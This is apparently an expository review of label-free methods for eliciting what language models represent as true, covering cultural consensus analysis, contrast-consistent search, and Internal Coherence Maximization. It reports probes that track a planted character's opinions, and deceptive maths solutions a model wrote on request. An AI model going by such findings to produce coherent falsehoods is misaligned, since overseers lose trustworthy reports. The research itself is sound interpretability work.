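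Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, made two further changes in what they call the infinite deep latent construct model. Ordinary consensus analysis estimates each answer separately, so it has no basis for predicting what a group thinks about a question nobody has asked. Gürkan and Suchow instead represent each item by its embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network has already learned for it. Each cluster has its own list of weights, and its answer is a weighted sum:

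T_vk = φ_k · ω_v,

where φ_k is the embedding of item k and ω_v holds the weights of cluster v. All clusters use the same embeddings and differ only in their weights. If a cluster rates whisky and cigars as risky, the model can infer its view of rum, because similar items have similar embeddings.

Their other change lets the number of clusters grow with the data. The model divides the respondents as if breaking up a stick. It breaks off a random fraction for one cluster, then a random fraction of what remains for another, and so on without end. Most of the pieces are tiny, and only some clusters end up with anyone in them. In practice, Gürkan and Suchow cap the number of clusters to save computing time.

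They tested the model on 40 sets of human ratings, covering the funniness of jokes, the riskiness of activities and technologies, the healthiness of foods, the effectiveness of leaders, and first impressions of faces. The joke ratings came from 5,000 internet users, and the face data contained over a million judgements. For each set, they fitted the model to about 80% of the items and predicted the ratings of the rest. With several clusters, the model explained 41% of the variation on average, compared with 33% for a version with the same embeddings but only one key. Every set was best fitted by more than one cluster, with an average of 4.8. In 23 sets, at least half of the respondents belonged to one cluster.

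These numbers suggest that a single consensus is rare in matters of taste and impression, but there is little reason to trust some of the clusters. The model divided the joke ratings into 12 clusters and the nutrition experts into two, yet it explained no more of the variation in either set than the one-key version did. When people judged the age of a face, the model found two clusters, but nearly everyone was in the same one. The leadership ratings produced six or seven clusters with the full model, ten when the researchers held competence constant, and one when they stopped allowing for some people spreading their ratings more widely than others. The number of cultures changed with reasonable statistical choices, much as Aunger's answer keys changed with the sample and the questions.

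The requirement that each person belong to exactly one cluster is also unrealistic. Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues point out in *When there is more than one answer key* that people acquire cultural knowledge from personal experience, informal learning and schooling. A midwife in Matlab may have learned about evil spirits at home and about the placenta in training. Gürkan and Suchow also accept that people can follow different norms in different settings. Similarly, an author in a training corpus can write one way in a textbook and another on a forum.

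The embeddings may matter most for language models. For foods, risks and leaders, they came from word2vec, an older system that learns from which words appear near each other in text. The same embeddings could predict the views of several clusters, using different weights for each. A linear probe is also a list of weights applied to numbers that a model has learned from text. If several lists of weights would each give a coherent answer key, a label-free method that returns one probe has selected one of those keys, and coherence alone doesn't explain why it should be the factual one.

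### Language models as informants

Consensus analysis requires more than one informant, so applying it to language models means using several models, several prompts or both. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used both. They asked ten models how someone from a given country would answer 146 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They covered ten countries and 12 domains, and worded the request in six ways, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. They compared these with the answers of the survey's respondents in that country.

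Their comparison uses two measures:

- Consensus consistency is the proportion of questions on which the models and the people have the same consensus answer. For each side, this answer is the average response, weighted by competence and rounded to the nearest option.
- Difference in variance compares how strongly each side agrees internally. Pothugunta and Lalor calculate the share of variation that the first factor explains among the models, and subtract the corresponding share among the people. A positive result means that the models agree with one another more than the people do.

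The results are averages over five ethnically diverse countries (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States) and five less diverse ones (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands).

| Domain | Consistency, diverse countries | Difference in variance, diverse countries | Consistency, less diverse countries | Difference in variance, less diverse countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
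| Corruption | .80 | +.228 | .88 | +.121 |
| Religious values | 1.00 | +.167 | .80 | +.176 |
| Happiness and well-being | .44 | −.031 | .36 | −.305 |
| Science and technology | .36 | +.202 | .48 | +.150 |

On corruption and religion, the models usually reached the human consensus but agreed on it more strongly than people do, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On well-being, the models matched fewer than half of the human answers. In the less diverse countries, they also agreed with one another much less than people did, so they had no comparable consensus of their own. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another more than people did, but usually on different answers from the human consensus.

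Pothugunta and Lalor describe the models' consensus on science as artificial and non-human. That may go too far, because they fitted only one answer key to each country. The models could share the outlook of a group within the country, such as its scientists or its heaviest internet users, and still fail to match the national answer. The national answer can also be one that nobody gave. If half of a country chose 2 on a ten-point scale and the other half chose 8, the national answer would be near 5.

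The domains are also hard to compare. The corruption questions have four answers and the science questions have ten, so an exact match is harder on science. The consistency figures for corruption, well-being and science each seem to rest on only 25 comparisons, five questions in each of five countries. The well-being questions ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine or income in the past year. Most people in Japan or the Netherlands presumably answer "never", and their agreement reflects similar circumstances more than a shared belief.

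A simpler reason to expect some inflation is that people in the survey gave their own answers, while the models predicted someone else's. Suppose 70% of a country would choose the same option. Sixty excellent forecasters, asked how a person from that country would answer, might all name that option and so agree perfectly, even if they knew about the other 30%. Pothugunta and Lalor set the models to give their most likely answer each time, which would have much the same effect, as it did in the bridge example.

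The 60 sets of answers were not independent either. Each model contributed six of them, and five of the ten models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes, much like informants who copy each other. Pothugunta and Lalor repeated the analysis separately for each prompt and each model, and found that the domain mattered more than the prompt or the model. This makes it unlikely that one odd prompt or model produced the results, but it doesn't correct for similarities between the models.

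Pothugunta and Lalor also pooled the models with the human respondents and estimated competence across the combined group. People scored higher than all ten models on well-being, migration, political participation, social trust and social norms, but in some other domains certain models scored higher than the average person. They caution that a model with a higher score does not have better cultural knowledge. A high score only means that the model's answers are close to the majority's, so a model that always gave the most typical answer would look like an ideal informant.

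The study bears only indirectly on label-free elicitation. Most of its models were post-trained and every prompt named a country, whereas label-free methods usually start from a base model and name no group. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) tagged data from successive training stages and found that explicit cultural signals decline sharply after pretraining. A base model may therefore have learned more distinct answer keys than its chat version shows.

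When one model plays several people from a country, their agreement is weak evidence that the country has a single view, because much of it may come from the model itself. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) used a panel of four simulated people for each of 20 countries and gave each panel 310 moral dilemmas. All 20 panels passed the eigenvalue test, with a median ratio of 23.3 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 22.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Even so, the four personas disagreed on about one dilemma in ten on average, and on as many as one in three in some countries.

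*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* avoids reducing each country to one answer. According to MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an account of the work from an AI university in Abu Dhabi, the researchers asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries and recorded the probability of every possible answer. They then measured how similar each model's answers were for different countries. One statistic, effective rank, counts the distinct patterns in these similarities, and another, the spectral gap ratio, measures how far countries share them. Together they separate four kinds of domain:

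| | Countries share patterns | Countries share little overall |
|---|---|---|
| Few patterns | House numbers | Religion |
| Many patterns | Food | Currency |

Religion is the clearest case of several consensuses, because countries fall into a few blocks that each share an answer. Fitting one answer key to all countries would find either no consensus or that of the largest block. Food is more mixed, since many countries share staples but dishes vary by region.

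The newer models all placed food next to currency, as if every country's cuisine were unique to it. The researchers conclude that these models learn national foods as separate stereotypes and miss what neighbouring cuisines have in common. The human evidence is less clear-cut. Eighty people ranked the domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries, and they also put national dishes near currency, at the country-specific end, though they expected convenience foods to be much the same everywhere.

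GPT-2, an older base model with 124 million parameters, produced answers that made all countries look alike in every domain. We would expect this from a model that had learned one general answer key and ignored the country's name, but we can't infer from such a small model whether a modern base model would do the same.

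## Contrast-consistent search and the character whose opinion it returned

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was the first label-free method that many researchers studied. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to find out what a model represents as true without relying on labels or the model's own answers. When other researchers added a fictional character's opinions to the prompts, CCS often returned answers that matched those opinions.

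### How the method works

CCS turns each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a contrast pair, two texts that are identical except that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researcher runs the model on each text and records its activations.

One of the two texts is true and the other false, but they also end in different words, and a probe could separate them by the last word alone. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise the activations by subtracting the average for all texts ending in "Yes" from each of those texts, then doing the same for "No". Suppose one activation is 8 for true "Yes" texts, 6 for false ones, 4 for true "No" texts and 2 for false ones. If half of each group is true, the averages are 7 and 3. Subtracting them leaves 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one, so a probe can still use this activation to separate true texts from false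 ones, but not "Yes" texts from "No" texts.

A linear probe then turns the activations into two probabilities: p⁺, that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, that the "No" text is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would also make it zero, so the second term rewards confidence. The second term is zero only when at least one of the probabilities is zero.

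| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | .2 | .01 | .04 | .05 |
| .5 | .5 | 0 | .25 | .25 |
| .9 | .9 | .64 | .81 | 1.45 |

The probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get its final answer. In the first row the average is .85, so the answer is "yes".

The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because a probe that got everything backwards would be just as consistent. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the reference labels and reported the better one. Their scores therefore depend on one piece of labelled information, and no score can fall below 50%.

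### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. On GPT-J, the closest of the six to today's base models, CCS scored 61.7% and zero-shot prompting 56.0%. These results are now mainly of historical interest. Wen and colleagues later found that CCS did much worse than their own label-free method on three benchmarks.

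CCS also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This doesn't establish that the model still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones. Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' outputs, so the extra text may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual.

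The facts, the majority view in the corpus and the annotators' view presumably agree on most of these questions, so the scores can't show which of the three CCS found.

### Would only a few features behave like truth?

Burns and colleagues argue that CCS should find truth because truth is consistent across negation, a property that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". In 2022, Collin Burns, the first author, suggested that a future model might represent both what is actually true and what a human would say is true, and that CCS might find either. He expected few other such features, because keeping track of whether Bill Gates, for example, would believe a claim would rarely help a model unless the prompt asked about him.

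If the list is short, a researcher could find every candidate and pick the right one with very little extra information. One bit, the answer to a yes-no question, is enough to choose between two candidates, and three bits are enough for eight. Burns usually imagined needing one to three bits, and thought that even needing ten, enough for 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

He also suggested a way to get the last bit without labels. On questions too hard for any person, the "what a human would say" feature should come out near 50:50, while a superhuman model's own view should be confident. This might work for questions that people know they can't answer, but it wouldn't work for the invented bridge, because the people who believe it has no nails are confident too. It also treats "a human" as one candidate, although encyclopedia writers and people who retell the myth would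 give different answers.

Burns, who invented contrast-consistent search, guessed that the only truth-like feature in the models of 2022 was roughly what a human would say is true, and so expected the method to recover a human view for the time being.

### Any answer key can get a perfect score

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that the loss can't single out truth. For any yes-no feature of the questions, however arbitrary, we can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when a question has the feature, and p⁺ to 0 and p⁻ to 1 when it doesn't. The two probabilities then always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero.

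The table gives p⁺ and p⁻ for three such probes, using the bridge again:

| Question | Reports the facts | Reports the corpus majority view | Reports whether the question mentions cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Does the bridge contain nails? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three true-false questions have eight possible answer keys, and all eight get a perfect score. The 40 statements that the Irvine students answered have about a trillion possible answer keys.

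Real probes are never perfect, so Farquhar and colleagues prove a second theorem for imperfect ones. The theorem shows that, for any probe and any chosen set of questions, replacing both probabilities for each question with one minus their value reverses the answers to those questions and leaves the loss unchanged, provided that the confidence term treats probabilities near 1 the same way as those near 0. The original formula didn't, and Farquhar and colleagues corrected it.

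A linear probe can learn only the answer keys that it can read from the activations, which will exclude most of the trillion, so the theorems don't show that CCS will learn a silly one. Which key it learns depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever favours one solution over another apart from the loss, such as the model, the wording of the prompt and the training procedure. Burns could therefore still be right that models contain few truth-like features, but that is a claim about what models learn, and the logical consistency of truth doesn't support it.

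### Random words and Alice's opinions

To see what CCS learns in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added features of their own to the prompts. They used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B (which Burns and colleagues had also tested), and a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. For each experiment, they fitted 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" first tested whether CCS probes could sort film reviews into positive and negative when either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each text. On Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes sorted the texts by the added word instead, some with 100% accuracy.

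This is surprising at first, because both texts in a contrast pair end in the same random word, yet the probe has to give them opposite values. It can do so by combining the random word with the label before it:

| End of the text | Probability from the probe |
|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 1 |

The final answer is then "positive" for every Banana review and "negative" for every Shed review. Normalisation doesn't remove this pattern, because the "positive" and "negative" texts both average .5 on it, leaving no difference to subtract. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) gives this explanation, which assumes that models represent such combinations as separate directions.

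Next, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews, gave a review, said that Alice thought it was positive or negative (chosen at random), and ended with "I think it is" followed by "positive" or "negative". On Chinchilla, the label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels still predicted the sentiment well, so that information was still present. T5-11B gave similar results, but on the instruction-trained model the effect usually appeared only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

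This result supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may not represent Alice's opinion, since it would give the same answers if it only checked whether the two mentions of "positive" or "negative" matched. The prompt also states that everyone agrees with Alice and always copies her answers, so completing "I think it is" with her view follows the prompt, and a consensus analysis of the people it describes would infer her answers as the answer key.

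In the third experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and the prompt contained solved examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company. The prompt also described her as an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on the company texts while doing well on the others.

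An ordinary accuracy score could easily hide this. If the dataset's 14 topics were equally common, a probe that reproduced Alice's answers exactly would be right on 13 of them and score 93%.

This is also the least secure of the three results. Other label-free methods mostly gave the correct topic on Chinchilla, and the instruction-trained model was accurate throughout. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect in three other models. Each text also ended with "Alice says" and a choice, so her wrong answer was arguably the true completion.

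The experiments tested whether consistency is enough to identify truth. An artificial case is adequate for that purpose, although a defender of CCS could fairly object that real datasets don't contain planted opinions. Alice never holds that a review is both positive and negative, so her opinions pass the negation test as well as the facts do. Anyone's settled opinions would pass it too, including those of a large group that shares a mistake.

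### Why the most salient feature wins

The consistency loss seems to contribute little to the accuracy of CCS. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that doesn't use the loss. It subtracts the activations of one text in each pair from those of the other and finds the direction in which the differences vary most, much as consensus analysis extracts a first factor. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy, about one percentage point below CCS.

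Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the loss in turn, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and five datasets on which CCS worked well. Accuracy fell by at most six points without the consistency term, and by between 26 and 35 points without the confidence term. A probe can be confident only if its direction produces large numbers, so the confidence term favours salient directions, meaning those in which the activations vary a lot.

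A probe can pick up the wrong feature because it is salient, even when nobody planted it. COPA, one of the original ten datasets, asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another. CCS did little better than chance on it. Schouten and Bloem replaced the search with a calculation that ranks every direction by strength and gives each an eigenvalue. One eigenvalue was well separated from the rest on a dataset of product reviews, but two were on COPA. The strongest direction on COPA tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

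Like the eigenvalue check in consensus analysis, this can reveal a second strong pattern, but a single dominant eigenvalue could still come from a shared misconception.

### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster normalisation. They average the activations of the two texts in each contrast pair, which cancels whatever differs between them, including which one is true. They then group the pairs by what is left, such as the random word, and normalise each group separately.

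In the Banana group, the pattern in the table above is 1 for every "positive" text and 0 for every "negative" one. Subtracting these averages leaves zero everywhere, so the pattern disappears. The real sentiment survives, because the group contains both good and bad reviews. On Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, this helped a good deal:

| Planted feature | Accuracy of CCS | With cluster normalisation | Probe fitted with labels |
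|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | .53 | .77 | .94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | .56 | .77 | .85 |

The effects were also weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On Mistral-7B, Alice's stated opinion made most of the CCS probes inaccurate, but only a few tracked her opinion. Her opinion distracted the probes more on other models, but still less than in the earlier study.

Cluster normalisation works when every review in a cluster shares the same stated opinion. It helps much less when a character's opinion depends on the question. Suppose one cluster contains all the company texts, and the anti-capitalist Alice gets every one of them wrong. If the correct answer is choice 1 for half of them, Alice's answer is choice 1 for the other half. Both sets of answers have the same averages, so normalising the cluster removes neither. The answers shared by a real group of people would usually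 be like Alice's, since they also vary from question to question.

Laurito and colleagues say their repair doesn't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates. They tested this on claims that included common misconceptions, using three prompts. The first asked whether an answer was true, the second added instructions to take the question literally and avoid myths, and the third presented those instructions as given to a Professor Smith. CCS scored .66, .73 and .76, respectively. With cluster normalisation it scored .65, .74 and .76, so the prompt still mattered about as much. A probe fitted with labels scored .81 with all three prompts. Most of the gain in CCS came from adding the instructions alone, which is similar to making a prompt look like an encyclopedia entry.

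### Knowledge or a simulated character

Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that later label-free methods will have the same trouble, even if they test for more than negation. A capable model can simulate other people's beliefs, and those beliefs will satisfy most of the tests that knowledge satisfies. The researchers also argue that a model will represent many such sets of beliefs, because representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps it predict text from the internet.

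They present this as speculation, and their experiments support it only in part. The probes on Chinchilla recovered the opinions of a character described in the prompt, not a real public's beliefs in a model without such a prompt. They also tried statements whose errors correlated with a political stance, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, offer some grounds for optimism. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers measured how well probes recovered the correct answers to hard questions in Bob's prompts. A score of 0 matches a probe trained on Bob's answers, and 1 matches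 a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

CCS scored .54 when the researchers fitted it only to easy questions from Alice's prompts. The models had evidently kept some record of the right answer that the probe could find, even while giving Bob's wrong one. When they fitted CCS to prompts from both characters, the score fell to .15. The method did much better when someone had already chosen the truthful speaker, and that choice is itself a kind of label. The models had also learned the correct answers as Alice's answers, so the experiment can't separate truth from the view of one reliable character.

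More recent evidence suggests that the answers a probe rates as true can change with the character the model is playing. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter chat model, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They used correct labels to fit a probe on general questions, including some in prompts that told the model to give the opposite of the real answer. They then replayed a scripted conversation in which an AI character describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe still separated true from false answers to general questions, but on questions about the conversation it rated the false answers as more factual.

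In a scripted argument between two AI characters about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. That example is harder to interpret because people disagree about the right answers. Stories that the conversation clearly presented as fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to role-play and doubt that the model's underlying knowledge changed.

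They also fitted CCS 100 times and kept the 70 probes that scored at least 90% on general questions. After the long conversations, these probes were often at or below chance on the topics discussed, and often below chance even on the general questions. The study covers only a few conversations, and its main model is post-trained, so a base model might behave differently. But the main probes were trained on correct labels and still followed the character, so adding labels to a method like CCS might not solve the problem.

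## Internal Coherence Maximization, and a task where it beats human judges

CCS compares each question only with its own negation, so a false answer key can satisfy this check as easily as a true one. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) also requires the answers to different questions to fit together. Wen and colleagues published the method in June 2025 and revised their paper in January 2026. They present the extra requirement as a response to Farquhar and colleagues' criticism of CCS.

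### Scoring a set of labels

ICM works with labels and never looks at activations. The researcher starts with unlabelled examples, each a claim followed by words such as "I think this claim is". To score a full set of labels, ICM leaves out one label at a time, puts all the other labelled examples in the prompt, and records how probable the base model finds the missing label. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

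P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples),

where D is the labelled set, xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. The best possible value is zero, which means that the model can predict every label with certainty from the rest.

A set in which every label is "true" would also be easy to predict. To rule out such sets, the researcher adds simple logical rules. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right, for instance, and if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that break a rule, and the full score is

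U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues start with 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30. At 50, the penalty for contradictions is very light. A contradictory pair lowers the score by two points, because the sum counts it in both orders, and raising the probability of a single label from .50 to .52 roughly offsets that. They found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly.

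### Searching for the best set

A set of 2,560 examples has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible answer keys, far too many to score. ICM looks for a good one with a version of simulated annealing, a kind of search that often accepts a worse solution at first and rarely does so later, which helps it escape from a poor start. It works as follows:

1. Choose eight examples and label them at random.
2. Pick another example, or return to one that already has a label. Unlabelled examples that share a logical rule with labelled ones are 100 times more likely to come up.
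3. Give the example whichever label the model finds more probable, given all the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent way of labelling the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by d points, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), then return to step 2.

The "temperature" T falls as the search goes on. At step n it is 10/(1 + .99 log n), with a minimum of .01. A change that lowers the score by five points has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth.

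The repair comes before the comparison so that a correct label can overturn wrong ones that contradict it. Otherwise the algorithm might reject the correct label. The search can also correct early mistakes when it returns to an example. In one test, Wen and colleagues started from labels that were all wrong, and the final accuracy fell only moderately.

The search takes about two to four steps per example. The labels then go into a prompt or serve as fine-tuning data, and the researchers measure accuracy on new examples. Unlike CCS, ICM doesn't need anyone to say which end of the scale means "true", because its labels are ordinary words the model has already learned.

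### A folk key and a factual key

Suppose, in an extension of the invented bridge example, that storytellers and engineers both write about the bridge, and that they disagree about four claims:

| Claim | Folk key | Factual key |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge contains no nails | True | False |
| Its builder drew no plans | True | False |
| It went up in a single night | True | False |
| It took two years to build | False | True |

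The last two claims can't both be true. Both keys follow this rule, so neither is penalized, and the choice between them depends only on mutual predictability.

Storytellers wrote 70% of the pages and follow the folk key on each claim 90% of the time. Engineers wrote the rest, but some have picked up bits of the legend, so they follow the factual key only 80% of the time. If the prompt contains three folk labels, a model that has learned these proportions will infer that a storyteller is almost certainly writing, and will give the fourth folk label a probability of .8967. After three factual labels, it will give the fourth a probability of .7968. With α at 50, the scores are

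folk key: 50 × 4 × log .8967 = −21.8
factual key: 50 × 4 × log .7968 = −45.4.

The folk key wins because it is more predictable. Labelling all four claims "true" would score −149.2, and only two points of that come from the broken rule.

Nothing in the calculation depends on which key is true, and surprisingly little depends on which is more popular:

| Pages by storytellers | Storytellers follow the folk key | Engineers follow the factual key | Score of folk key | Score of factual key |
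|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 80% | −21.8 | −45.4 |
| 10% | 90% | 80% | −35.6 | −44.7 |
| 70% | 80% | 90% | −44.8 | −25.0 |

When storytellers write only 10% of the pages, 27% of all pages give the folk answer to any one claim, but the folk key wins. In the last row, 59% of pages give the folk answer, but the factual key wins. A majority vote on each claim would give the opposite result in both cases. Three labels are usually enough to identify the kind of author, and after that the score depends mainly on how closely such authors follow their key.

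So in this idealised case, ICM returns the view of whichever group has the most predictable answers, which may not be the majority view in the corpus. That group could be scientists with a well-tested theory or people who believe an often-repeated legend.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) analyse a closely related score in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of an answer key as the logarithm of its joint probability, which the model can compute by predicting the first answer with no context, the second from the first, and so on. In one of their examples, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup is more popular on fries, at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people have mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, although it isn't the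 favourite for either food.

A group's size affects this score more than it affects ICM's, but size counts only once, while the group's reliability counts again for every claim. When storytellers write 10% of the pages, the joint probability is higher for the factual key if there are only four claims, and higher for the folk key if there are 19 or more claims of the same kind.

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that maximizing coherence might lead to a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has learned a vast number of facts, and that most false theories would clash with them. Their guarantee also requires the true key to be more coherent than the average key the model would produce. If it isn't, they accept that the search may settle on a coherent falsehood. Even when the condition holds, a false key could score higher than the true one, as the legend does here.

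Coherence can expose some falsehoods. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to hard maths problems and deceptive ones that were meant to be wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when they were scored individually. But honest solutions to related problems helped predict one another more than deceptive ones did. These deceptions were written on request and weren't based on a shared false theory, so a popular legend could be much more coherent than they were.

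Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows how a search for coherence can settle on a single character. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model, 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, and repeatedly replaced each answer with a new one written in light of the others. The emotional answers barely changed, but the scientific ones came to resemble them. The model eventually described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They say they chose the clearest of three set-ups, and the experiment concerns style rather than truth.

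### A consensus without visible informants

The comparison with cultural consensus theory is an interpretation, since Wen and colleagues do not discuss the theory. Both methods infer an answer key from agreement. Romney and colleagues measured how often different students' answer sheets matched, while ICM measures how well a single model's labels for different questions fit together. That model was trained on the writing of many authors, and it can predict the fourth label in the bridge example only because it has learned which claims tend to appear together.

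This leaves out much of what makes consensus analysis informative. That method estimated each informant's competence, so Romney and colleagues could see who had the most influence on the answer key. They could also see when a key did not represent a shared belief, as with hot and cold remedies in Guatemala. ICM returns labels and a score, and a high score doesn't show whether the labels came from engineers or storytellers, or whether a very different key scored almost as well.

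A researcher could recover some of this by running the search from many random starts and comparing the results. If two very different keys both scored highly, the training text would probably contain at least two consensus clusters. A researcher who kept only the highest-scoring key would miss this.

ICM also inherits the problem of copying, since storytellers who all relied on one guidebook would give highly predictable answers. In consensus analysis, a researcher can at least ask the informants where they got their answers.

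One of Wen and colleagues' experiments suggests that ICM's mistakes follow a pattern. They compared its labels with an equally accurate set with randomly scattered errors. When used as examples in a prompt, the ICM labels gave substantially better results on new questions. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) reports a similar advantage, of about eight percentage points, on two collections of opinion surveys. We would expect this if ICM returned a coherent answer key with its characteristic errors, much as the Irvine students' consensus included Burton as Spartacus. Another, simpler explanation is that random errors make a prompt confusing.

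### Guessing who wrote a blog

If ICM could only reproduce the judgement of most people, it should do badly on tasks where most people judge poorly. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. The task was to pick the post more likely to be by the man, and the reference labels came from the bloggers' self-reported gender.

Five annotators, native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, were right on 60% of 100 test pairs. ICM reached 79.7%, almost the same as the 80.5% that the base model achieved with reference labels. With only 100 pairs, the human figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, which is too little to explain ICM's lead of almost 20 points.

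The table compares this result with three others:

| Task | Source of the test labels | ICM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a blogger's gender | Bloggers' own reports | 79.7% | 80.5% with reference labels |
| Check solutions to maths problems | Worked solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% with reference labels |
| Choose the better assistant response | Majority of four people | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |
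| Choose the better poem | A preference invented by the researchers | No better than chance | 50% by guessing |

The gender result is good evidence that ICM is not limited to what people can judge. ICM's success here probably has little to do with opinions about who wrote the posts, since few people will have published such opinions. But the training text contains a great deal of writing by men and women, and a model that detects differences between the two kinds of writing can better predict how a document continues.

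This result is weaker evidence that ICM would find the truth when a popular belief contradicts it. People have stereotypes about how men and women write, but the test posts were not chosen to contradict them. The model could even have beaten the annotators by applying common stereotypes more consistently.

The maths task has the same limitation. Wen and colleagues took school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, collected several solutions to each from language models, and had Llama 3.1 8B, a base model with 8 billion parameters, classify each solution as correct or incorrect. The reference labels are unusually accurate because anyone can check the arithmetic. ICM scored within about a point of training on those labels, and ten points above CCS. But people share no popular misconceptions about the answers to these problems. Wrong solutions can err in many different ways, like the random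 errors in Krestnikov's experiments, so there is no obvious rival set of labels for ICM to recover.

### Preferences, shared and private

On the Alpaca dataset, the task was to decide which of two assistant responses was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues compared ICM with training on human labels, each from a single annotator. ICM scored 2.5 points higher when tested against the majority view of four annotators, so its labels were a better guide to that view than single annotators' judgements were.

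ICM can beat individual human judges without superhuman ability, because individual judgements contain slips and personal quirks, and aggregating them removes some of these. The result fits the view that ICM recovers a shared human standard, which may not be the right one.

Wen and colleagues designed the poem task to be impossible for ICM. They imagined someone who always prefers poems that mention the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. They asked the base model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, since nothing in the prompt revealed the preference, and people who write about poetry don't generally judge poems by whether they mention the sun.

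Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can only find concepts that are salient to the model. A consensus analyst would add that one person's preference isn't a consensus. The search still returns labels when it fails to find the intended ones, and here they may well have reflected a more ordinary taste in poetry. Without the reference labels, a researcher might not have noticed the failure.

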